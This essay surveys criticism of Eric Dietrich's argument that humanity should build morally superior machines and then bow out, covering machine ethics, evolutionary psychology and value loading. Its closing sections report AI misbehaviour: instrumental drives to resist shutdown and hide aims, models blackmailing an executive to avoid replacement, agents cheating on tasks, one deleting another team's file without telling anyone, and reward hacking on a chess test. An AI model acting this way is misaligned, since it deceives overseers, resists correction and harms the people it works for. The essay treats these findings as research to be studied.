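# Critical responses to Eric Dietrich's case for replacing humans with moral machines

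## Dietrich's argument and who has answered it

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence, joined Binghamton University in 1988 after some years as an engineer and researcher in AI. Between 2001 and 2011, he argued in print that humans should build machines morally better than themselves and then let their species die out.

Writers on the future of AI now use "successionism" for the view that it would be good, or even required, for machines to take humanity's place. Dietrich does not use the word, but he holds the stronger version, that people have a duty to bring the change about. Some successionists welcome the machines because they would be cleverer than people. Dietrich expects that too, but his main reason is that they would behave better towards each other and the rest of life on Earth. He wants people to build moral machines, meaning machines that act well for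 moral reasons. Machine ethicists, who study how to give computers a sense of right and wrong, also call these "artificial moral agents". A factory robot that stops when somebody steps too close avoids doing harm, but it is not a moral machine in this sense because the person does not matter to it.

### The texts

Dietrich first published the argument in 2001 as "Homo sapiens 2.0: Why we should build the better robots of our nature", a six-page piece in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He edited that journal, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) lists the piece among his editorials, separately from his research papers. In August 2006 he gave a keynote address on the same theme at a conference on computers and philosophy, and the journal printed it the next year as *After the humans are gone* (2007). A four-page essay for general readers, also titled *After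 The Humans Are Gone*, appeared in the magazine *Philosophy Now* in May 2007. The last version, *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), is a chapter in *Machine Ethics*, a Cambridge University Press collection edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who placed it in the closing part, "Visions for Machine Ethics".

### The argument in six steps

Dietrich does not number his premises. The reconstruction below keeps to his 2011 chapter, *Homo sapiens 2.0*, which states the argument most fully.

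1. Humans have a duty to become more moral. Morality, for Dietrich, is behaviour that takes account of others, and it comes in degrees. At their present level people still do horrible things every day to one another and to animals. Nobody ought to do horrible things, and people can stop only by improving. He thinks morality is peculiar in this respect. Nobody has a duty to get better at mathematics, music or sport, and where a duty to improve does exist, as in medicine or government, he puts it down to the moral side of the work.

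2. Evolution has left humans morally bounded. Dietrich models the phrase on the limits to what people can know. It means that there is a threshold beyond which humans are unlikely to grow morally. Natural selection gave them strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and he traces much ordinary wickedness to these. He grants that evolution also made people moral, and that large brains let some of them see how to extend their morality. He does not think education can carry the species much further.

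3. Machines can have human intelligence without human vices. Intelligent machines must be possible, he reasons, because people are intelligent machines already, made of meat. He adds computationalism, the theory that thinking is computation. If it is true, the human mind runs on algorithms, and finding them is only a matter of time. A machine that ran on such algorithms would have no evolutionary past to pull it towards cruelty.

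4. What is worth keeping in humans can pass to the machines. Dietrich's examples are art and science. The machines would in time do better science and mathematics than people do. He expects better art from them as well, though he admits that humans may not care for it.

5. So humans must build the machines. If the better part of human nature can go into a machine, Dietrich holds, people have a duty to put it there.

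6. Then humans should "exit, stage left".

Between its first and fifth steps, the argument makes an easily missed shift from a duty to become better oneself to a duty to build better machines. Dietrich does not defend this shift, and a person does not become better by building a better machine. The name *Homo sapiens 2.0* may make the shift easier to accept, because it presents the machines as the next version of humanity, so that building them looks like self-improvement. This is an interpretation of the title, and Dietrich does not offer it himself.

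Dietrich gives two brief reasons for the last step. The first is that once better machines exist, continued human life would be pointless at best and harmful at worst. The second is that humans will die out even if they refuse to go, as some ninety-nine per cent of species have, and nature is very unlikely to supply a replacement. Natural extinction is a fair reason to build successors, but a much weaker reason to leave early, since the machines could exist whether humans departed at once or lasted another million years. The case for leaving therefore depends mostly on the claim that humans would be useless or a nuisance in a world of moral machines.

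Dietrich does not say in either the essay or the chapter how humans are to exit. He writes of ushering in "our own extinction" and of bowing out "with some dignity", phrases that could describe a generation agreeing to have no children or something far worse. He sets no date, describes no way of deciding the matter, and does not mention people who might refuse. In a parenthesis in 2011, he remarks that the machines, being morally superior, would not kill anybody off. It follows, though he does not spell it out, that humans would have to bring about the exit themselves. A critic has to choose which exit to attack, because an objection to killing people does not apply to a proposal that they stop having children.

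### What changed between 2007 and 2011

Dietrich states his conclusion, including the part about intelligent machines, in the first paragraph of his essay for *Philosophy Now*, then turns to the damage that humans do to other species. He reports that up to a fifth of all living species could disappear within thirty years, and cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half would be gone in a century if the destruction continued at the same rate. "So, humans are asteroids," he writes, and he concludes that one can make a moral case for humanity to extinguish itself, and soon. This part of the argument does not involve the machines.

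Dietrich takes much of this back a page or two later, where he allows that art and science did justify humanity's continued existence until AI became a real possibility. So although his argument, taken alone, sounds like a complete case for extinction with or without machines, by his own account people may stay if nobody can build their successors. The 2011 chapter makes the same concession almost word for word. This makes objections to the third step, the claim that machines can have human intelligence without human vices, especially important, because an opponent who refutes that claim doesn't need to show that humans are better than Dietrich says.

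Dietrich's 2011 chapter drops the statistics on mass extinction, keeping only a phrase about the flourishing of all life on the planet. It adds a duty to improve, which the 2007 essay lacks, and a unifying idea that Dietrich calls the Copernican turn. A child first learns that other people are real beings like itself, with fears and hopes, who can feel pain and joy. The difficult step is to reason that since others are like me, and I matter, they matter too. Dietrich names this after Copernicus because it removes a person from the centre of the universe, as Copernicus removed the Earth in 1543. On his account, the more fully people complete the turn, the more moral they are. The turn also moves them to act, because to see that somebody else matters is already to have a new reason to act.

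The Copernican turn brings a different idea of how to make a machine good. In Dietrich's 2007 plan, the builders would first discover the algorithms of the human mind, then remove at least some of the parts that make people behave abominably. Dietrich suggested that one way to make the result moral would be to install "our best moral theories", by which he meant theories that consist of universal truths and apply fairly to all beings. His example of such a truth is that harming another being is normally wrong. He included "normally" because he expected that a society of machines would have some bad or defective members and need to deal with them.

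In the 2011 chapter, Dietrich does not propose installing theories. He now says that reason alone cannot produce concern for others, since many people are both intelligent and evil. He attributes the opposite view to Kant and places himself closer to Hume, for whom moral life depends on feeling. He says machines would also need sympathy, and he briefly explains how they would acquire it. He is also more confident about the outcome than before. He thinks moral machines would instantly complete the Copernican turn, which humans have not completed in 200,000 years. But he expects human-level machines to be many decades away, if not centuries.

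The chapter also adds racism to the essay's list of human vices, which covered child abuse and rape. This was partly a return to earlier material, since Dietrich's manuscript of *After the Humans are Gone* refers readers to the 2001 paper for a fuller analysis that includes racism and sexism.

Critics have good reason to take Dietrich at his word, although the 2007 essay could be read as a satire on human conduct, with the extinction included for effect. He headed its central part "A Modest Proposal", the title under which Jonathan Swift suggested in 1729 that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. The chapter makes the satirical reading hard to believe. In it, Dietrich concedes that his claim might seem outrageous but insists that plain rationality leads to it. He also wrote the chapter for an academic collection whose other contributors were discussing real machines.

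### Who names him

Few critics have answered Dietrich's argument. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy sum it up in two sentences and reply in a few more in their 2015 survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of advanced AI. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, counts six works that cite Dietrich's *After the Humans are Gone*. They include the philosopher Steve Torrance's "Machine ethics and the idea of a more-than-human moral world", which appeared in the same 2011 collection as Dietrich's own chapter, Raymond Turner's encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of computer science, and a work by Dietrich himself. These works may cite Dietrich without criticizing him, and judging by their titles, only Torrance's paper has much to do with the morality of machines.

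None of the letters in issue 62 of *Philosophy Now*, the issue after Dietrich's essay, mentions him, though they respond to other articles published alongside his, including Mary Midgley's on security and Brenda Almond's on adoption by gay couples. The letter closest to his subject is from Gordon Haines of Woodbridge in Suffolk, who was answering an article in favour of spreading human life through the universe. Haines thought it time to stop treating human life as sacred above every other consideration, and to aim for quality of life over quantity, a view that Dietrich would welcome more than his opponents would. The letters in issue 64 discuss character education, Plato's myths and Richard Dawkins, and again none addresses the proposal that humanity should end.

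Most of the arguments that bear on Dietrich's six steps come from people writing about other questions, such as whether a computer can be a moral agent, what evolution explains about violence, or whether a world without people could be better than one with them. These arguments may defeat one of his steps, but they are not replies to him, and he has had no occasion to answer them.

### His attitude to critics

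Dietrich reports more objections to his argument than appear in print. In 2007 he wrote that he had received several over the past few years, and said of them, "None work." He does not say what they were or who made them. His audiences are a likely source, since he had spoken on the subject at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in October 2001 and at the 2006 conference, but this is a guess.

He then devoted about half of the essay to one objection that he considered new. He calls it Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg. It is the worry that a purely scientific outlook leaves the world pointless and without wonder, so machines brought up on nothing else would produce neither art nor science. This is a comfortable objection for him to choose, because anyone who raises it has already granted that the machines would be good and have full inner lives, and disputes only whether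 everything valuable in humanity would pass to them. It therefore challenges only the fourth of his six steps. He does not give comparable attention to the doubts that trouble most readers first, about whether anybody could build such a machine and why its existence should oblige people to disappear.

Dietrich also briefly addresses a few other objections. He tells those who would rather improve people through education, in effect, that they have nothing to lose by trying, but that he does not expect it to work. He answers those who point to art and science by saying that machines can carry on both.

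The 2011 chapter leaves out Weinberg's Problem and mentions no critic of the proposal. Its four references include neither the 2001 paper nor the 2007 essay. Dietrich had answered critics of his other work. When commentators took issue with his paper on computationalism in 1990, he published a set of replies in the same journal that year, and in 2001 he and the psychologist Arthur Markman answered a critic of their work on theories of cognition. He did not continue the debate over replacing humanity in *Philosophy Now*, whose page for him lists only the 2007 essay. The later writings he had listed by December 2017 include a book on religion and papers on paradoxes in science and on dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. None of the titles after 2011 suggests a reply to critics of his case for replacing humanity.

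## Whether morality can be built into a machine

Dietrich holds that building a successor to humans requires both giving a machine human-level intelligence and making it moral. He grants that intelligence alone would not make the machine moral, because it would still lack sympathy. He calls sympathy a felt emotion, so only a conscious machine could have it. In three paragraphs of his 2011 chapter, he moves from an intelligent machine to a conscious one, then to a sympathetic one, and finally to one that cares about everybody.

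### From intelligence to sympathy

Dietrich admits that nobody knows what produces consciousness. But he reasons that humans are machines with human-level intelligence and are conscious, so "consciousness is got for free". He thinks it "virtually certain" that a machine as intelligent as a person would be conscious. He says nearly the same of a robot cockroach, because he thinks most animals, and maybe all, are conscious.

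This shows that intelligence and consciousness occur together in creatures that also share metabolisms, nervous systems and ancestors, but not which of these brings consciousness with it. Birds fly and have feathers, but building a machine that flies does not give it feathers. A builder who does not know what produces consciousness also cannot tell whether she has copied that cause in a machine.

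Dietrich could have made a stronger argument. David Chalmers, the philosopher he cites on dualism, argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that anything with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious too, whatever its material. That principle would cover a machine running the algorithms of the human mind, but not one that reached human intelligence another way, such as by training on large amounts of text. A faithful copy of the mind would also presumably include its vices, and the more of these the builders removed, the less they could rely on the machine's resemblance to a human mind as evidence that it was conscious. This trade-off is inferred from Dietrich's plans, and he does not discuss it.

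Even people who want to build moral machines avoid relying on machine consciousness. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan note that experts disagree about whether silicon could ever be conscious, and they mostly limit their defence to machines that are not. Dietrich has returned to the subject in *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (Dietrich, Fields, Sullins and colleagues, 2026), which has chapters on consciousness, on whether language models have changed the debate about it, and on whether AIs with bodies could be ethical agents.

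The step from consciousness to sympathy is harder to follow. Dietrich says that sympathy is awareness of an inner state, that of making the Copernican turn from "I matter" to "others matter too". On this account, sympathy follows once a machine makes the turn. Earlier in the chapter, however, he says that the turn is not purely intellectual and that sympathy is part of it. If sympathy is part of the turn, the builders must supply it beforehand, and he does not say how. If the turn produces sympathy, then reasoning creates concern for others, which is close to the view of Kant's that he rejects.

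Dietrich might reply that the two grow together, as they seem to in children. His footnote on child development mentions genetic endowment and environment among the things researchers study. But a child starts with some capacity for empathy and people who look after it, and a machine would have neither unless somebody provided them.

The intelligent but evil people whom Dietrich cites against Kant reveal another gap in his argument. A skilled torturer knows that his victim feels pain as he does, and counts on it. He can agree that he matters to himself and that she matters to herself, and still torture her. To conclude that she has a claim on him, he must first believe that he matters in a way that gives everyone a reason to respect him, which is already a moral belief. Dietrich does not explain how a machine would acquire it. This objection and the one about ingredient and product are inferences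 from his text, not points made by a published critic.

*The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who hope to design benevolent machines, but its argument also applies to the same step in Dietrich's case. The essay argues that a machine could not comprehend human longings unless it had longings of its own. It quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that only living things have needs, because they must keep renewing themselves to survive. Dietrich's account of moral growth begins with seeing others as beings with fears and hopes like one's own, which a machine without needs could hardly do.

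Jonas may be wrong, since a robot that has to find power and avoid damage also has something to lose. Still, Dietrich ought to say what his machines would want. In 2007 he assumed they would have "desires, concerns, hope, cares, and beliefs", but he did not say where these would come from once the builders had left out the evolved ones.

Dietrich calls the last step, from caring about some beings to caring about all, "a triviality", and says the machines would know that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. He gives no separate argument for this step, though his view of human nature suggests one. If evolved loyalties are what slow people in taking it, a mind without those loyalties would not be slowed. But a machine that cared equally about a wolf and a deer would have a reason to help each, and equal concern would give it no way to choose between them when the wolf can live only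 by eating the deer.

### The word "normally"

Rules might help a machine choose what to do, and Dietrich's 2007 essay offers the rule that harming another being is "normally" wrong. But surgeons cut people open, employers turn applicants down and courts lock up burglars. The word "normally" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify them. Dietrich had in mind the exception of dealing with bad machines, but even then the machines' police would have to work out which machines count as bad before they could use the rule. AI researchers use the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of stating fully what a machine should do.

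Dietrich's 2011 chapter has a better example, which he uses to illustrate the fine distinctions that people learn to make. He says a parent may take a child to the dentist even if she dreads it and cries bitterly, but may not take her on a roller coaster if she reacts the same way. A camera might record the same frightened, crying child and insistent adult in both cases. To tell them apart, a machine would need to know that tooth decay brings worse pain later, and that a small child cannot weigh that pain against her fear. It would also need to know that people ride roller coasters for fun, so a child's dread removes the reason for going. And it would need to know why the decision belongs to a parent, since a stranger who took the child to the dentist would alarm people.

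A programmer might try the rule that adults may frighten children for the sake of their health. This rule allows a parent to take a child to the dentist but not on a roller coaster. It also allows a parent to scare children into eating their vegetables by making up terrible things that will happen if they don't. Adding a ban on lying would prevent this, but it would also prevent a dentist from telling a child that the chair is a spaceship.

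The New Atlantis essay poses a similar puzzle, in which a child asks a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The right answer may depend on how much fat a growing child needs, whether he has eaten his dinner, and how sad he is. The essay concludes that the robot would first have to resolve open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law. Teenage babysitters manage without resolving them. The essay sets this high standard because the people it criticises hoped to guarantee good behaviour, whereas Dietrich promises only a vast improvement on humans, "not perfect angels". The example still counts against him, because it shows how much ordinary knowledge a machine needs before it can apply even a simple rule.

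### Leaving something out

Writers on AI risk use the term value loading for the wider task of giving a machine the values its makers intend. Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex, in that no short description captures them, and fragile, in that a powerful machine with almost all of them could still create a worthless future. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

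Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm made a related argument in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) about what a superintelligent machine might do if it followed a moral theory to the letter. One told to maximise pleasure, for instance, might rewire people's brains to keep them in permanent bliss.

These arguments concern powerful machines in general, but they bear on Dietrich's 2007 plan to copy the mind's algorithms and then remove some of the parts responsible for wickedness. The attachment that makes a father favour his own child over a stranger's also makes him get up at night to care for that child. Builders who removed the favouritism might lose the devotion too. If they left out boredom, they could lose the art and science that Dietrich wants the machines to carry on.

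The fragility thesis is open to doubt, because people's values differ a good deal and few would call a monk's life worthless for lacking something they prize. But a missing value is more dangerous in a machine with the power to remake the world around the values it happens to have, and Dietrich's machines would have the planet to themselves.

### Teaching by example

Formosa and Ryan point out that machines became experts at the board game Go even though people struggle to spell out how an expert plays it. They suggest that something similar may happen with morality, in which case nobody may need to write the values down.

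Liwei Jiang and colleagues tried this in 2021 with Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. Without anyone having to list the exceptions to "normally", Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. Other developers add written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a short list of principles, then trains on the results. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is far longer, gives reasons for its instructions, and generally favours good judgement over fixed rules.

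This work largely answers the specification problem posed by Dietrich's examples. A current chatbot can explain why the dentist case is permissible and the roller coaster case is not, though no programmer wrote a rule about either. The work does much less to support his recipe, because Dietrich wanted the machine to care about the child, and a machine can give the right answer without caring about her. Good answers also don't establish how a system will act.

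A machine that learns from examples also depends on where they come from. Dietrich remarks that whole societies thought slavery decent as recently as 150 years ago. A machine that learned from their judgements would probably have agreed with them, whereas he expects his to see at once that slavery is wrong. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) also uses the example of slavery to argue against engineers who treat ethics as whatever most people believe. Written principles could correct some of the errors in the examples, much as abolitionists appealed to principles that slaveholders professed. But somebody would still have to choose the principles and decide when they should override the examples.

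### Whether machines would reason better

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) criticize Dietrich's claim that the machines would be morally superior. They quote his 2001 paper as an example of the belief that machines would be better moral reasoners than people.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine could be morally better than people only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge it by and people could know that standard. Philosophers have raised serious objections to every account of how anybody knows moral truths. If a machine found a moral truth that had escaped everybody, people would have to take its superiority on faith. Dietrich writes instead that once the machines exist, "it will be obvious that they are better than we". He is surely right about some cases, since nobody needs a theory of moral knowledge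 to see that a machine that never rapes or steals is better than a person who does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more convincing about cases where a machine reaches a surprising conclusion. Their example is a self-driving car that kills its one passenger by driving off a cliff to save five people in another car, a choice that not everybody would agree was correct.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement, and that there is no prospect yet of machines that have them. They also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose their own moral skills. By 2011 Dietrich agreed that morality needs feeling, so the first objection leaves only a doubt about whether anyone can build machines that feel. The second hardly matters to his plan, since no people would remain, though the critics do not say so.

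Formosa and Ryan reply with another example, in which a self-driving car must either hit a tree and kill the person inside or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but the car could have time to take moral considerations into account. They think this is better whether or not objective moral truths exist. The example shows that the car might deliberate more than a driver does, but not that it would weigh the considerations well. On emotions, they answer that a machine may not need them to decide well, even if people do, and that engineers could give it something that works like guilt without the feeling. Dietrich can't use this answer, because he thinks felt sympathy is essential.

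*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate and often conflicting replies by eight authors. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, edited the collection containing Dietrich's 2011 chapter. They agree with him by name that evolution has left people inclined to favour themselves and their group, and that machines without this bias could learn to be more ethical. But they want the machines to serve as role models that help people to improve, and they say that machines should not act on their own where there is no consensus about what is right.

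Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, comes closer to Dietrich without naming him. He thinks that people could build what Kant called a "holy will", a being that follows the moral law spontaneously. He tells those who first demand a standard of moral truth that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimum for machines to share. Erica Neely agrees that nobody should wait for certainty, since people already act without it. She expects a machine to consider more factors than a person can, but otherwise to do its best without a guarantee of being right, as people do.

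Alan Winfield, who builds robots that follow simple ethical rules, is the most skeptical of the group. He thinks fully moral machines are so distant that they are only of theoretical interest, and he is not persuaded that they would reason better than people. He reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Winfield was warning about hackers, but a builder's mistake could presumably have the same effect.

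### A decision of one's own

Sparrow, who does not cite Dietrich, thinks the whole project misunderstands ethics. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another decade in poorer health. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

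Sparrow expects most readers to think Adam shallow for consulting an app about his father, though they would not object to a man using one to work out his mortgage payments. The mortgage calculation has the same answer whoever does it, but the decision about his father belongs to Adam, and he will be the one to feel remorse if it goes badly, whatever advice he took. Sparrow also argues that the weight of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. A machine has had no such life and could not feel remorse, so no choice it made would be a moral decision of its own. Sparrow applies this equally to machines that follow programmed rules and to machines that learn from examples.

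Sparrow's point about advice does not affect Dietrich, whose machines are not meant to counsel anyone, but his point about remorse does. Sparrow doubts that people could ever credit a machine with real remorse, because they could not tell whether its output matched anything inside. They would need to see remorse in the machine's face and body, and in its place in their daily lives. He suspects that if a machine met that test, it would no longer be clear that it was a machine. That would not trouble Dietrich, who believes that people are already machines. But the argument suggests a difficulty for anyone who means to leave the world to such beings, because people would first have to judge the machines' sympathy from the outside.

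### Ends or acts

In his 2007 essay, Dietrich proposes to install "our best moral theories" in machines. He also says that these machines, though far more moral than people, won't know whether morality depends on the ends an action serves or on the action itself. The leading theories differ on this question. John Stuart Mill judged conduct by the happiness it promotes, while Kant held that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, so no machine can obey both theories where they conflict.

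Dietrich gives a partial answer in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), though it concerns people rather than machines. He reports that his colleagues at Binghamton defend incompatible moral theories and never convert one another. All of them know that slavery is wrong, he says, but no two philosophers will give the same explanation of why. A machine could likewise know that many things are wrong without knowing what makes them so. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point, noting that every plausible moral theory condemns killing people for fun, and that there is broad agreement on the rules of war and on medical ethics. The theories also agree about rape and child abuse, the vices Dietrich discusses at most length, so a machine could avoid these without settling the question of ends and acts.

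Dietrich's paper on philosophy creates a different problem for his 2007 plan. In it, he argues that political leaders and activists turned opinion against slavery, and that philosophers had to catch up, apart from a few such as Mill on women's rights. Dietrich does not say so, but if moral theories lag behind moral progress, builders who install the best ones available will also install their blind spots.

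The theories conflict in the kind of case that "normally" was meant to cover. Suppose the machines could save several of their number by destroying a defective one that has not yet harmed anyone. A machine that judged actions by their consequences might destroy it, while one that held such killing wrong in itself would refuse. The Andersons would not let a machine settle a disputed case like this alone, but Dietrich's machines would have to, because no people would be left to ask.

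## Whether machines without an evolutionary past would behave better

Dietrich is content to leave the planet to machines because they would have no evolutionary past. He claims that evolution built the worst of human conduct into human nature and that upbringing cannot remove it. He mostly takes for granted that a being that never evolved would not behave this way. This second claim does not follow from the first, because a machine could behave just as badly for reasons unrelated to evolution.

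### The evolutionary evidence

Dietrich takes his evidence from research on stepfathers, rape and hostility to outsiders. Critics of that research were responding to the scientists who did it, but their objections also apply to Dietrich because he adopts its conclusions.

Dietrich writes that the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed is whether the child has a stepfather. His 2011 chapter gives no source for this, but his 2007 essay cites *Homicide* (1988), by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. He compares such stepfathers to langurs, monkeys whose males kill the previous male's infants when they take over a troop.

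*Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, a review that defends the evolutionary account, describes 29 men in the south of England charged with battering a baby to death. Fifteen were stepfathers and fourteen were the presumed fathers. In the general population, fathers living with children of that age outnumbered stepfathers by more than a hundred to one, so a stepfather was over a hundred times as likely to face such a charge.

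Critics mostly dispute why stepchildren are abused and killed more often. The philosopher David Buller argued in *Adapting Minds* (2005) that officials suspect abuse more readily when a stepfather lives in the home, though this bias probably affects counts of deaths less than counts of injuries. Temrin (2024), in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, found that stepchildren were overrepresented among the victims of men who killed a child in their care. He also examined a rival explanation, that criminal behaviour and mental health problems are more common among stepfathers. If they are, the lack of a blood tie accounts for less of the difference than it seems to.

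Daly and Wilson themselves do not think men resemble langurs in this way. They hold that natural selection shaped parental love to favour a parent's own offspring, and that a man who lacks such love for a crying child has less to restrain his temper. On that account, men have no evolved urge to kill stepchildren, and affection that grows in other ways can also restrain them. Most stepfathers never harm a child, and adoptive parents choose to raise unrelated children.

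Dietrich's account of rape follows Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's *A Natural History of Rape* (2000). He says that most victims are between 16 and 22, when women are near their most fertile, that most rapists are young men, and that rape occurs in every society and in many other animals. He concludes that rape is either an adaptation, which would mean that selection favoured men who raped, or a by-product of other adaptations for mating. Thornhill leaned towards the first view and Palmer towards the second.

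The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry replied to the adaptation view of rape in *Nature* in 2000, citing American data in which 29 per cent of victims were under eleven, too young to conceive. The by-product view is less vulnerable to this objection but also less informative, since writing poetry is presumably a by-product of some adaptation too. Rates of rape matter more for Dietrich's purpose. In 1981 the anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday classified 95 tribal societies and put 47 per cent in a group where rape was rare or absent, and 18 per cent in a group where it was common. Dietrich denies that any society is wholly without rape, and he may be right. But if people with the same evolutionary inheritance commit it often in one place and seldom in another, something besides evolution governs how often it occurs.

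Dietrich traces racism to group selection, in which groups whose members help one another outlast groups whose members do not. He says that where groups compete, this process encourages kindness within the group and animosity towards others. In a computer simulation that Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published in 2007, generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders evolved together, which supports him. Many biologists doubt that group selection did much to shape human beings, though hostility to outsiders could have evolved another way.

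A bigger problem for Dietrich is how easily people redraw the lines between groups. In 2001, Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides showed volunteers an argument between two racially mixed teams. When teammates wore shirts of the same colour, the volunteers sorted the speakers more by team and less by race after only a few minutes. Dietrich agrees that historical accident determines which groups a person hates, but he does not consider how much good a society could do by deliberately changing the conditions that shape those divisions.

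### Improving people instead

Dietrich says that the capacity for being bad is "an intrinsic part of our humanity", but people can use a capacity less without losing it. The criminologist Manuel Eisner has estimated that homicide in western Europe fell from tens of killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century, much too fast for evolution to have changed human nature. Steven Pinker drew on such figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Critics have attacked his statistics on war, but the fall in homicide is harder to dismiss. Dietrich's argument works only if people are already close to the limit of how much they can improve, and he offers no way of finding that limit.

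Dietrich dismisses education in one sentence, saying that it "pretty obviously" doesn't work. In 2007 he predicted that teaching would either fail or need "draconian social measures". A programme in Chicago used no such measures, but taught teenage boys to slow down and question their first reaction in a confrontation. Sara Heller and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in randomised trials, arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50 per cent while the programme ran. Halving these arrests for a year or two falls far short of making people "very moral", as Dietrich wants, but it is a substantial improvement.

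The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu agree with much of Dietrich's diagnosis. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that human morality evolved for life in small groups and is inadequate for dealing with climate change or with weapons that could kill millions. They doubt that education will be enough and want research into moral enhancement, which means using drugs or genetic changes to make people more altruistic and fair. Nobody knows whether this would work. Oxytocin, a hormone enthusiasts often suggest, made Dutch volunteers favour their own countrymen in experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2011. The philosopher John Harris objects that people who could not do wrong would lose a freedom that makes good conduct worth having.

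The proposal to morally enhance humans is still awkward for Dietrich. His 2007 plan requires scientists who could remove the worst parts of the human mind from a machine copy, and he does not say why people with that knowledge could not treat humans themselves.

### Reasons to misbehave that did not evolve

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine could behave selfishly even if nobody had made it selfish. He imagined a robot whose only aim is to win at chess. It cannot win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. More computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to acquire more, if necessary by breaking into other computers. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that staying in existence and acquiring resources help with almost any aim, and that hiding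 the aim helps too if people would otherwise interfere with it. AI researchers call it misalignment when a machine pursues aims other than those its makers intended.

Neither writer was answering Dietrich, who could reply that a robot that cared about people would not rob them to win at chess. But then the robot's sympathy would make it safe, and its lack of an evolutionary past would contribute nothing. Its safety would depend entirely on value loading, which is difficult.

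Dietrich's own account of evil also leaves open the possibility that machines without an evolutionary past would do evil. He sets aside Hitler, Pol Pot and the September 11 terrorists, saying that science has no good explanation for such people, though he suspects that evolution plays some part. He points vaguely to "broken minds" and rare circumstances, but a machine's mind could also break.

A machine might also pick up faults from humans. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined a program that had learned word associations from text on the web. They found that it linked European American names with pleasant words more closely than it did African American names, even though it had no group of its own to favor. The copied mind in Dietrich's 2007 plan would inherit human faults more directly.

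Training can give a machine new faults. Developers reward a machine for output that scores well, which strengthens whatever produced that output, much as natural selection preserves traits that help organisms reproduce. If cheating scores well, training can strengthen cheating. Dietrich does not discuss this parallel, but it means that training may incline a machine to do wrong even if it has no evolutionary past.

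### How present machines behave

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. In one test, a model handling email for an invented company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result fits Omohundro's argument, but the models may have been imitating the many stories in which a cornered character does the same.

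Cheating on ordinary work is a better comparison with the everyday vices that concern Dietrich. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete their tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. He describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and told nobody.

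The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8. Even so, the worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, and neither had evolved. How developers build a machine evidently matters much more than whether it has an evolutionary past.

The problem extends beyond one company's tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. However, some of what testers call cheating may be misunderstanding. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined ability as what the model could work out for itself, it did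 not use the program in any of five games, and lost all five. Five games are too few to settle much, but they suggest that clearer instructions can sometimes prevent apparent cheating without any improvement in the model's character.

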